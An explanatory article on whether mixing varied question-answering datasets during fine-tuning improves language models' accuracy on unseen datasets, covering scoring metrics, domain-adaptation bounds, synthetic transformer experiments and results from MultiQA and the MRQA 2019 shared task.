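# Does training-task diversity improve out-of-distribution generalisation when language models are fine-tuned on question answering?

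## Fine-tuning, question-answering datasets and the ways they can vary

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pre-trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a general text predictor to a particular job, often answering questions. They can choose from dozens of published question-answering datasets and fine-tune on one, on several similar ones, or on a deliberately mixed collection. People often expect the mixed collection to produce a model that copes better with questions unlike any in its training data. Researchers have been testing this since 2019, first on reading-comprehension models and more recently on the kind of model behind chat and reasoning systems.

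Pre-training comes before fine-tuning and uses far more text. It adjusts a neural network's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the network gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words in a very large corpus, much of it from the web. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates the two stages with a single fact. In pre-training, Google's T5 model had to fill the gaps in a sentence about President Franklin Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. In fine-tuning, it was asked when Roosevelt was born without being given a passage to consult, so it had to answer using information stored in its parameters during pre-training.

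*ADAPT* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2025), a study of how to divide training among tasks, sets out the standard fine-tuning procedure. Each question and its answer form one string of text, and the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. The loss is about 1.39 when p is 25% and about 0.11 when p is 90%. Each training step picks a dataset at random, draws a few of its examples, computes the loss and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The proportions in which the datasets are picked are called the mixture. Training stops when it reaches a fixed total of tokens, examples or steps, called the training budget.

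### Question formats

Question-answering datasets differ most visibly in the form of their answers. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* by paying crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the words in each paragraph that answered them. It has 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. In other datasets, the answer is chosen from a list of options, is a yes or a no, or is written in new words.

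| Format | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive (copy a stretch of the passage) | What did the masons build the lighthouse from? | local granite |
| Multiple-choice | What is the lighthouse made of? (A) brick (B) granite (C) timber | granite |
| Yes/no | Was the lighthouse still working in 1940? | no |
| Free-form, also called abstractive | Why did Maud Tressel stop keeping the lamp? | the station shut down |
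| Closed-book (no passage) | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |

The closed-book example cannot be about Orrin Point, because no model could know about a lighthouse that does not exist. Roberts and colleagues compare the format to an exam for which the student must memorise everything beforehand. It overlaps with the other four formats, because it concerns what the model may consult and they concern the shape of the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026), for instance, tests the same models on questions with and without a passage that contains the answer. The other four are not sharply separated from one another either. As *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) points out, an extractive question is in principle a multiple-choice question whose options are all the possible stretches of the passage.

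For years researchers built separate systems for separate formats, often with architectures designed for one format. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, instead wrote four of the formats (all but the closed-book one) as plain text, with the question first, then any lettered options, then any passage, and a separator between the parts. They added no format label, so the model had to infer from the wording whether to copy from the passage, choose an option or answer yes or no. One model can train on all datasets written as text in and text out, so the choice of datasets in the mixture starts to matter.

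### Trained and untrained data

If a team fine-tunes a model on SQuAD, SQuAD is a source dataset. Testing the model on SQuAD questions kept back from training measures in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new examples from the source datasets. Testing it on a collection of pub-quiz questions that played no part in fine-tuning measures out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the quiz collection is the target dataset. Many papers call the first kind of test "in-domain" or "held-in" and the second "out-of-domain" or "held-out". *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) follows the usual layout. It selects the best versions of its small models by their scores on the in-distribution datasets, then tests those versions on six datasets not used in training.

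Researchers disagree about how much a target dataset must differ from the source datasets to count as OOD, and some require much more than a new dataset. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset that shared a cluster with it.

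In zero-shot testing, a fine-tuned model answers a target dataset's test questions without having trained on any of that dataset's examples. In transfer, it first trains on some of them. Talmor and Berant (2019) tested both in *MultiQA*, a study of ten reading-comprehension datasets, and called the zero-shot case "generalization". Their transfer runs used up to 15,000 target examples. Other studies use far fewer. For example, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave their models twenty in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*.

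Zero-shot accuracy reflects what the model can already do on the target dataset, including whether it answers in the target's style. A model that has learned to reply "it closed in 1931" will score badly on a dataset whose expected answer is "1931". Training on a few hundred target examples could fix this without teaching the model anything about the subject. Transfer accuracy therefore depends on both existing ability and how quickly the model learns a new dataset's conventions, so a gain in one score is weak evidence for a gain in the other.

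"Zero-shot" can also describe a prompt that contains no worked examples. "Few-shot" prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt but does not change the model's parameters, so it is not transfer in the sense above.

### Number, variety and volume

"More diverse training data" can mean more datasets, more variety or more volume. Variety, or task diversity, is how much the training tasks differ in subject, format and required skill. Volume is the amount of data. Three small invented mixtures, each compared with the same starting point, illustrate how any one of these can change while the other two stay fixed.

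| Mixture | Contents | Datasets | Kinds of task | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | two sets of sports trivia, 6,000 questions each | 2 | 1 | 12,000 |
| More datasets | four sets of sports trivia, 3,000 each | 4 | 1 | 12,000 |
| More variety | one set of sports trivia and one of yes/no questions about rental contracts, 6,000 each | 2 | 2 | 12,000 |
| More volume | the same two sets of sports trivia, 12,000 each | 2 | 1 | 24,000 |

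Suppose a study compares the starting point with a model fine-tuned on eight datasets of 6,000 questions each, covering trivia, contracts, school science and short stories. OOD accuracy rises from 40% to 46%. The second model trained on 48,000 examples instead of 12,000, from eight datasets instead of two, with four kinds of task instead of one. Any of these differences could account for the six-point gain, as could a single dataset that happens to resemble the target. Repeating the comparison would not separate these explanations. Training on 48,000 sports-trivia questions would at least show how much volume alone improves accuracy.

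Studies differ in what they hold constant. Talmor and Berant trained on 75,000 examples, either all from one source or 15,000 from each of five. This kept the number of examples constant but let the number and variety of datasets rise together. Wei and colleagues added clusters of tasks one at a time, starting with the cluster that had the most tasks, so each addition brought a new kind of task and several new datasets at once.

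With k datasets of n examples each, the total is N = k × n, so even a careful design cannot raise k without changing n or N. The "more datasets" mixture above keeps N fixed and halves n. Meng and colleagues faced the same choice with small networks trained from scratch on problems about integers and permutations, in sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tasks. They fixed the number of training steps because they thought a difference in total budget was the more worrying confounder. Their 20,000 steps of 64 examples give 1.28 million draws. A model trained on one task spends them all on it, while sixteen tasks with equal shares get 80,000 each. As partial checks, they doubled the steps for one sixteen-task model and, in another run, removed from the eight-task set the task most closely related to the test. The removal also left fewer tasks with more practice each, so it did not cleanly isolate the effect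 of the missing task either.

Comparisons of training volume depend on the unit. In the training collection that Kadasi and colleagues used, translation has more examples than question answering (1.18 million against 0.47 million) but fewer tokens (about 73 million against 106 million). The number of tasks depends on how they are divided, and the same collection has 207 question-answering tasks but only 16 summarisation tasks. Sampling also affects how often a model sees each question. Khashabi and colleagues gave each dataset an equal share of every batch on average, whatever its size. SQuAD has about 87,000 training questions and MCTest, a set of questions on children's stories, has about 1,400, so a given MCTest question came up roughly sixty times as often as a given SQuAD question.

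Diversity is harder to measure than quality or complexity. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes diversity as how much of the space of possible examples a dataset covers and how little its examples resemble one another. It distinguishes this from quality (whether the examples are correct) and complexity (how difficult they are). Researchers measure diversity by word overlap, by labels such as task type, topic or language, or by distances between numerical representations of the texts. These measures can give different results. For example, trivia questions about football and opera share few words but require the same skill, so a dataset containing both is diverse by word overlap but not by task type. A claim that a training mixture was "diverse" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure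 was used.

### Scoring an answer

Multiple-choice and yes/no answers are easy to mark, since the model either gives the right option or doesn't. Extractive and short free-form answers are harder, and SQuAD set the conventions for them. Exact match gives credit only if the predicted answer is identical to a reference answer, once the scorer has removed punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of predicted words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of reference words that are in the prediction:

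F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two people who answered the same question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer answer is the reference and the shorter is the prediction, exact match is 0. Without its article, the reference has four words. The prediction has two, both correct, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer uses the best match, then averages over all questions.

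Neither exact match nor F1 measures meaning. If the reference is "in 1874" and the model answers "not in 1874", F1 is 0.8 even though the answer means the opposite. Exact match can mark correct answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that it had marked wrong and found that 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing (an actor's full name in place of "Kate Mulgrew", for example). Another 20 were correct but missing from the reference list. This matters especially for OOD accuracy, because a model that has learned the answer style of its source datasets may lose points on a target dataset for style alone. A newer remedy is to have a second language model mark the answers. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-30B-Instruct compares each answer with the reference and returns true or false.

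Scores from different question formats are not on the same scale. Khashabi and colleagues used F1 for extractive questions, accuracy for multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences, for most free-form questions. An average over such datasets is a convenient summary, but a five-point difference on one may not be equivalent to a five-point difference on another.

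### Instructions and checkable answers

Much of the recent evidence comes from two kinds of training that go beyond plain question-answer pairs. One is instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction followed by the desired answer. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of their 62 datasets, with instructions such as translating a sentence into French or judging whether one statement follows from another. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews labelled by sentiment also yielded requests to write a review. Researchers hope the model will learn to follow instructions in general, including ones it never trained on. Question answering becomes one family of tasks among several, so variety includes translation, summarising and sentiment as well as other kinds of question.

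Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, rather than giving it answers to imitate. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced it under that name in *Tülu 3*, an openly published recipe for the training that follows pre-training. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. At every step, the model generates several answers to a question, the checker returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the update makes the correct ones more likely. Lambert and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting version. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant approach for models that reason at length before answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that the method works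 only where the output can be checked objectively, so it suits questions about capital cities but not most "why" questions. With the most widely used algorithm, a question yields no learning signal when every sampled answer to it is wrong, so a dataset that is far too hard for the model can take up a large share of the mixture and teach it nothing.

In December 2025, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* still described the effect of fine-tuning on OOD generalisation as "a little-understood topic". For mixtures of question-answering data, the uncertainty is about whether variety raises accuracy on datasets the model never trained on, and how much it lowers accuracy on the datasets it did train on, since training on one source leaves fewer steps for the others. It is also unclear whether either effect depends on model size.

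## Why varied training could help on unseen questions

The usual case for a varied mixture is an argument with three premises.

1. Question-answering datasets share structure: some skill that raises accuracy on one of them also raises it on others.
2. A varied mixture exposes that structure, because habits that pay off on only one dataset earn less when the training set contains several.
3. The target dataset shares the structure too.

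If all three assumptions hold, a model that fits a varied mixture should do better on a dataset it never trained on. The argument may fail if any of them is false. For example, close reading of a passage helps on SQuAD and on questions about contracts, but not on closed-book trivia.

### A shortcut and a rule

Suppose two datasets, A and B, contain yes/no questions about short passages (all numbers here are invented). A model could use a shortcut and answer "yes" whenever the passage repeats most of the question's words. This is right on 90% of A, whose writers tended to copy phrases from the passage into questions with a "yes" answer, but on only 40% of B, whose writers tended to copy them into questions with a "no" answer. The model could instead check whether the passage supports the claim in the question. It applies this rule imperfectly and gets 85% on both datasets.

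Fine-tuning on A alone favours the shortcut, which scores 90% there against the rule's 85%. Adding more questions from A would not change that. On an equal mixture of A and B, the shortcut averages 65% and the rule still gets 85%, so fine-tuning favours the rule. The rule scores higher whenever B supplies more than a tenth of the questions, because the shortcut scores 40 + 50p percent when A's share is p.

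On an unseen dataset C, where the shortcut is as unreliable as it was in B, the model fine-tuned on A would get 40% and the model fine-tuned on the mixture would get 85%. On A, the mixture model would score five points lower than the other model, because the rule does slightly worse than the shortcut there.

The example depends on two assumptions that may not hold for real mixtures. First, the shortcut must fail somewhere in the mixture. If it were right 90% of the time in both A and B, it would still be the most accurate method after mixing. Second, the model must use a single method throughout. A model that can tell the two datasets apart by their style could apply the shortcut to A and the rule to B, for an average of 87.5%, which beats the rule alone. Its method on C would then depend on which dataset C resembles.

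There is evidence from medical imaging that networks do exploit the source of an example in this way. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using data from one hospital or from two. They split the test images into four groups (diseased and healthy, from each hospital) and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy, even though the test included images from that hospital. They attribute this to differences in how common diseases are in each dataset. Pneumonia, for instance, appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another, so a classifier that recognises the hospital from artefacts in the image can use it to guess the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on the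 groups where such guessing works and fell on the groups where it doesn't.

Because the two-hospital training set was larger, Compton and colleagues repeated the comparison after cutting it down to the size of the one-hospital set. The share of comparisons that got worse rose from 43% to 51%, which suggests that some of the benefit of a second source came from the extra data. Balancing the rate of disease across hospitals often but not always helped.

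X-rays differ greatly from questions, and this experiment measured accuracy on the hospitals used in training, not on a new one. But the same mechanism can easily occur in question answering. If 70% of the answers in one yes/no dataset are "yes" and 40% in another, a model can gain several points of accuracy just by recognising which dataset a question comes from. Real question-answering tests contain shortcuts too, so training on a mixture can remove some shortcuts while adding this one.

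### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put the trade-off into an inequality. They considered classifiers that give one of two answers, trained on a source and tested on a target. With high probability, every classifier in the class under consideration satisfies

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples of source and target inputs grow.

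The source error is how often the classifier is wrong on the source distribution. This is the part that training tries to reduce.

The quantity d measures the distance between the source and target inputs for this class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class have a rate of disagreement on source inputs and another on target inputs, and half of d is the largest gap between those rates across all pairs. Two datasets can therefore differ in many ways, such as spelling, and still be close if the differences don't affect how often the classifiers disagree. Estimating d doesn't require target answers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, on the principle that the easier this is, the further apart they are.

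The last term, λ, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. If no classifier does well on both, λ is large, and a low source error does not guarantee a low target error.

To apply the inequality to the shortcut example, suppose the class contains only the shortcut and the rule, and the two make mistakes independently within each dataset. They then disagree on 22% of questions in A and 57% in B and C.

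| Term | Source is A alone | Source is an equal mixture of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Method with the lower source error | shortcut | rule |
| Source error | 10% | 15% |
| Half the distance to C | 35% | 17.5% |
| Best joint error | 30% | 30% |
| Bound on the error on C | 75% | 62.5% |
| Actual error on C | 60% | 15% |

Mixing in B raised the source error by five points but halved the distance, so the bound fell, though much less than the actual error did. A bound of 62.5% is also higher than the 50% error expected from guessing on a yes/no question. Bounds of this kind are often this loose. When Ben-David and colleagues tested theirs on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target, the distance alone exceeded one half for book or DVD reviews. The approximate bound still had roughly the same shape as the measured error, and more distant sources gave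 higher target error.

For several sources, Ben-David and colleagues proved a version of the bound that uses the distance between the target and the weighted mixture as a whole. It is tighter when some mixture approximates the target better than any single source does. This is the best theoretical support for mixing, but it requires a single classifier with low error on both the entire weighted mixture and the target. Mixing could equally make the bound worse. If A had already resembled C, adding B would have increased both the distance and the source error. Variety therefore doesn't improve the bound by itself, but moving the training mixture closer to the target does.

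Language models answer in free text and belong to a very large class of functions, so nobody can compute these terms for them with any precision. The inequality is more useful as a checklist of what a training mixture might improve or worsen.

### What shared structure means

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, asked how many tasks, and of what kind, a learner needs to find the structure the tasks share, whereas Ben-David and colleagues took the classes and distributions as given. In their model, the answer to an input x in task j is f_j(h(x)), apart from noise. The function h is a representation that all tasks share, and f_j is a simpler function specific to task j. For reading comprehension, h might turn a passage and question into a record of who did what and when, and f_j might turn that record into a copied phrase or a "yes".

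The learner gets t training tasks with n examples each, and uses them to estimate h. It then gets m labelled examples of a new task and learns only the small part. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error on the new task is at most

(1/ν) × √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t)) + √(C(F) / m)

C(H) is the complexity of the shared representation and C(F) is that of a task-specific part. The diversity of the training tasks, ν, measures how well they cover the features in h. If the tasks are all alike, training covers only a "narrow slice of the representation", in the words of Tripuraneni and colleagues, and doesn't help with a new task that needs some other feature.

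Increasing either the volume of training data, n·t, or the variety of tasks, ν, shrinks the first term of the bound. Splitting the same volume among more tasks increases t·C(F) in the numerator, because the learner has more task-specific parts to fit, so the bound gets worse unless the extra tasks also raise ν. When h and the f_j are linear, ν depends on the direction that the training tasks cover least, so forty sets of sports trivia could leave it close to zero.

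When the training tasks cover the shared representation well, a new task can require far fewer examples. In one of their cases, the inputs have d dimensions, but only r combinations of them matter. Learning the new task from scratch with m examples gives an error of about √(d/m), compared with √(r/m) after good training on other tasks. With invented values of d = 1,000 and r = 10, the new task would need a hundredth as many examples to reach the same error.

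Three assumptions limit what this implies for question answering. Inputs must come from the same distribution in every task, which is clearly untrue of trivia and rental contracts. The model must be able to represent the true h, and a small model may be unable to. The learner also gets labelled examples of the new task, so the result applies to transfer and does not guarantee zero-shot accuracy.

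### Small transformers on synthetic tasks

Theory does not settle whether real networks find the shared structure when it exists. Researchers have tested this by training small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) from scratch on mathematical tasks whose structure they control. The model reads a prompt containing example inputs and outputs of a hidden function, such as a linear formula with unknown coefficients, and must predict the output for one more input. A "task" here is one hidden function or one family of them. Working out the function from the prompt alone, as in few-shot prompting, is called in-context learning.

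These experiments train networks from random parameters rather than fine-tuning a language model on question answering. A pre-trained model may have much of the shared structure before fine-tuning starts. The experiments can still test whether the argument holds at all, in conditions where its premises are true by construction.

**Learning speed.** Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers on six families of functions, alone and in every combination. When a model trains on a single family, the loss typically stays on a long plateau, barely moving, and then drops suddenly. They gave each combination the same number of examples per step, divided equally among its families. The table shows the average number of steps before the loss left the plateau for three of the six families.

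| Families trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Product of two hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

When trained on all six tasks together, the model learned linear regression in about a nineteenth of the steps it needed when trained on that task alone. Only a sixth of the examples in each step were linear, so it needed roughly a hundredth as many linear examples.

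Kim and colleagues think the plateau is the time the network takes to learn something all the families need. To test this, they took a model that had just left the plateau on one family and trained it on another, which it usually learned faster. They could not identify what the families share. One obvious candidate was a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of an item in the prompt and copies what followed it, but training a model on that first did not help much. One exception was a task built from random automata (simple symbol-processing machines), which shortened the other families' plateaus even though they did not shorten its own.

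Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derived a speed-up mathematically for a simplified, single-layer transformer. They compared two families of linear function that overlap in some directions with one family covering all the same directions. Both families provide training signal on the shared directions, so the network learns those first, and the remaining directions then start from a better position. If κ is the fraction of each family's directions that the other shares, the ratio of the main part of the training time to that of the single family is about

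(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

The ratio is 1, meaning no speed-up, both when the two families have nothing in common (κ = 0) and when they are the same (κ = 1). Variety therefore speeds learning in this model only when the tasks are related but not identical. The greatest gain is about 17%, at κ ≈ 0.17. Kim and colleagues measured a much larger effect when they paired linear regression with one other family, which cut its plateau by about 60% on average. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect but leaves most of its size unexplained.

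**New tasks from the same family.** Learning trained tasks quickly doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on new ones. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of distinct linear functions in training while holding the total at 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 functions, the model in effect memorised them and did badly on any other. With more, it began to handle new functions but did somewhat worse on the trained ones. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (roughly 16,000 and 33,000), more data per function made the model better at memorising, while above it more data made the model better at new functions. Larger networks had a higher threshold, which fits the idea that they have more room to memorise.

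*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this kind of switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising gives a lower training loss, but it is a more complex solution, and its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The general solution is simpler, and networks tend to learn simple solutions first. At intermediate levels of diversity, the paper's models learned the general solution early, then switched to memorising as training continued. The time before this switch grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Two experiments with identical mixtures could therefore support opposite conclusions about diversity because one trained for longer.

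Raventós and colleagues varied only the number of training functions, which they drew from the same distribution as the test functions. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the similarity of the training functions. They used linear functions of ten inputs, each with the same fixed size, so that each function corresponded to a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained each model on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, which form a cap on a sphere, and tested it on directions all over the sphere, including those opposite the centre of the cap. Models trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere. When the outputs were noisy, the change came at about 135 degrees.

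Success beyond the training range did not require training on every direction, but full performance on the missing directions required training on most of them. In ten dimensions, the threshold was a cap of about 120 degrees, which contains about 94% of all directions. The threshold was much the same in three dimensions, where such a cap contains 75%. Some ability to handle directions outside the cap appeared earlier, from about 45 degrees.

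Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models on a grid of cap widths and numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Training on few tasks from a wide cap gave poor results everywhere. Training on many tasks from a narrow cap gave good results on new tasks inside the cap but poor results outside it. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap did well both inside and outside it, so neither number nor variety made up for a severe lack of the other. Variety also had a drawback. When the prompt contained few examples, the narrowly trained models beat the standard general method of fitting a line on tasks from their own cap, because they had in effect learned to expect tasks from that cap.

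Kwon and colleagues also tested what happens when the third premise fails and the target lacks the shared structure. They proved that their simplified transformer, trained on several families, can solve any linear function that is a combination of the directions in training, including combinations absent from training. For functions at an angle θ to the space of those combinations, the squared error has an extra term, q·sin²θ, where q is the number of directions that training covered. With q = 10, this term is 2.5 at 30 degrees and 10 at a right angle, and adding more examples to the prompt does not remove it. They found the same pattern in a small GPT-2, a standard multi-layer transformer.

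Models can also fail on new tasks that are combinations of their training tasks. Even the narrowest cap that Goddard and colleagues used contains directions that can be combined to make every other direction, yet the models trained on it failed outside it. The training tasks of Kwon and colleagues gave much broader coverage because they were spread evenly in every direction of each subspace.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) compared training distributions for models that write computer programs. One distribution was diverse overall, and another maximised variety in what the programs do. The model trained on the diverse distribution solved about 19% of problems at the first attempt, wherever the problems came from. The second model solved 30.5% from its own distribution but only about 10% from the others. Averaged over the three test distributions, the diverse model solved about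 19% and the second about 17%, so they differed mainly in how their successes were spread. The second model's training data was varied too, but in only one way. A question-answering mixture could be narrow in the same way if it covered dozens of subjects but contained only short extractive questions.

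## Training on several question-answering datasets and testing on an unseen one

In tests on real question-answering datasets, whether training on a varied mixture gives better results depends mostly on the baseline, which may be a model trained on an average single source, the best single source or the target dataset itself.

### Accuracy on an unseen dataset

Talmor and Berant used ten reading-comprehension datasets, five of which were large enough to supply 75,000 training examples each: SQuAD, NewsQA (questions about CNN articles), SearchQA and TriviaQA (quiz questions with passages from the web), and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs). They treated TriviaQA as two sources because its questions come with either Google snippets or Wikipedia pages as the passage. They took exactly 75,000 examples from each of the six sources so that size would not affect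 the comparison.

They fine-tuned two models on every source. DocQA was an older design whose only pre-trained part was its word vectors. The other was built on BERT, a transformer that Google had pre-trained on Wikipedia and books.

For each target dataset, Talmor and Berant compared a model trained on the target with the best of the models trained on another dataset. The second model's exact-match score was on average 31.5% lower in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 34. The loss could be larger in practice, because a developer would not know which source is best without testing them all. On new SQuAD questions, a BERT model trained on SQuAD scored 78.0 and one trained on NewsQA scored 60.4, while the average over all five sources other than SQuAD was 42.0.

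A model can lose accuracy even when the questions stay the same and only the passages change. On TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia passages, the BERT model scored 50.1 after training on Wikipedia passages and 43.3 after training on Google snippets. The wording of questions also matters. WikiHop's questions are built from database entries and aren't phrased as sentences. Training on the best other dataset gave a score of 12.6 on WikiHop, compared with 52.9 for training on WikiHop itself.

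Pre-training reduced these losses. On average, BERT scored 21.2% higher than DocQA on unseen datasets. The gains were large for passages from Wikipedia or news and modest for web snippets, which look less like BERT's pre-training text.

### One source or several

Talmor and Berant tested their mixture (15,000 examples from each of the five large datasets, so again 75,000 in total) on the five datasets that had supplied no training examples. One was ComplexQuestions (CQ), a set of real Google queries with web snippets as passages. The six BERT models trained on single sources scored as follows on CQ:

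- SQuAD: 23.6
- NewsQA: 24.1
- HotpotQA: 27.7
- SearchQA: 30.3
- TriviaQA with Wikipedia pages: 30.3
- TriviaQA with Google snippets: 35.4

The individual source datasets averaged 28.6, and the mixture scored 34.0. The mixture beat every source except the best, which scored 1.4 points higher. Training on CQ itself gave 30.8, because CQ has only 1,300 training examples.

The table gives the same comparison for all five targets, again in exact match with the BERT model.

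| Target | Average single source | Best single source | Mixture of five | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQ | 28.6 | 35.4 (TriviaQA, Google) | 34.0 | 30.8 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 15.8 | 19.7 (TriviaQA, Google) | 18.2 | 27.1 |
| ComQA | 23.2 | 28.6 (TriviaQA, Google) | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| WikiHop | 8.9 | 12.6 (TriviaQA, Wikipedia) | 11.7 | 52.9 |
| DROP | 5.1 | 9.1 (HotpotQA) | 8.6 | 17.9 |
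| Average | 16.3 | 21.1 | 20.7 | 36.1 |

The mixture beat the average source on every target but beat the best source on only one. Talmor and Berant report that it fell short of the best source by 3.7% on average. With the same amount of training data, mixing therefore protected against a poor choice of source but did not, on average, improve on the best one.

Training on a mixture protects against choosing a poor source, which is useful because the best source changes with the target. The best single source across all five targets, TriviaQA with Google snippets, averages 18.7, two points below the mixture. The worst, SQuAD, averages 13.1.

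A second set of experiments shows how hard it would have been to guess the right training dataset. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) ran a competition, described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, in which every team trained on the same six question-answering datasets and no others: the five large ones above and Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages. *Generalizing Question Answering System with Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the entries. The team fine-tuned XLNet, a newer pre-trained model than BERT, on each dataset separately and on all six together, and tested every version on six unseen datasets.

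| Training data | Talmor and Berant: average exact match, five unseen targets | Su and colleagues: average F1, six unseen targets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 13.1 | 61.5 |
| Natural Questions | not used | 61.0 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 55.1 |
| HotpotQA | 16.9 | 54.4 |
| TriviaQA (web snippets) | 18.7 | 48.8 |
| SearchQA | 18.0 | 35.7 |
| All sources mixed | 20.7 | 63.2 |

The two columns use different scores, so only the rankings can be compared. SQuAD was the worst source in the first experiment and the best in the second, while SearchQA went from second best to worst. The type of passage in the target datasets probably explains the change. Three of the five targets in the first experiment use web snippets, as SearchQA and TriviaQA do, while the six in the second use Wikipedia, exam texts, film plots, scientific abstracts and textbooks. This fits the error bound described earlier, in which mixing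 datasets helps to the extent that it brings the training data closer to the target.

In both experiments, the mixture scored highest among the options that used the same training data for every target. Su and colleagues' mixture scored higher than the best source for each target on three targets and lower on three; those best sources average 62.5 F1. The mixture also drew on about 517,000 examples, roughly six times as many as SQuAD alone, so its slight lead is weak evidence that variety itself helped.

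Su and colleagues also found that training on the six datasets one after another gave a lower average F1 than shuffling them together (62.0 against 63.2). However, the sequential model did better on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school pupils. They attribute this to RACE's similarity to Natural Questions, the last dataset in the sequence.

### More data and better pre-training

Talmor and Berant also kept the five sources and their equal shares fixed while increasing the total from 37,000 examples to 375,000. Exact match on the five unseen datasets rose by 26% on average. This gain comes from the additional examples, since the diversity of the sources did not change.

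The 26% overstates the typical gain because it averages relative increases, and one dataset's increase was much larger than the rest. DROP, which requires arithmetic and comparisons between numbers, rose 79%, from 6.3 to 11.3, while the other four targets gained about 13% on average. In points, the average over all five rose from 19.1 to 22.5. Individual scores also fluctuated as the number of examples grew. WikiHop, for example, scored 12.3 with 37,000 examples and 11.7 with 75,000, so differences of about a point in these experiments may be noise.

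Increasing the data tenfold added 3.4 points, while replacing an average single source with the mixture at a constant 75,000 examples added 4.4. These results don't show that variety matters more than volume, because the 4.4-point gain depends on how bad the average source is. None of the five datasets has 375,000 examples, so it is also unclear whether a narrower training set would have gained as much from the extra volume.

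In the MRQA competition, where every team had the same training data, the choice of pre-trained model accounted for much of the difference in scores. Fisch and colleagues tested the entries on twelve unseen datasets, six of which they kept secret until the end. Their own baseline, BERT-large trained on up to 75,000 examples per source, averaged 61.8 F1. Baidu's D-Net won with 72.5, combining the predictions of one model based on XLNet and another based on Baidu's own ERNIE 2.0. The next three entries all used XLNet, with Apple's scoring 70.8 and the other two 70.5 and 69.0.

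The teams also tried various ways to get more out of the six sources:

- Apple's team found that models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA alone did poorly on all the targets. Reducing the share of these two datasets in the mixture raised the overall score.
- The same team added passages that did not contain the answer, so that the model could learn to reject them. This gained up to 1.5 points of F1 on unseen development datasets and up to 4 on the source datasets.
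- A team from 42Maru and Samsung tried to stop the model from recognising which dataset a question came from, the habit that hurt the X-ray classifiers in the previous section. A second network guessed the dataset from the model's internal representation, and the training rewarded the model for making this guess fail. The gain was 1.9 points with the small BERT and 0.4 with the large one.
- Two teams trained on additional tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. One gained 0.7 points. The other, Baidu's, gained nothing and left the tasks out of its final system.

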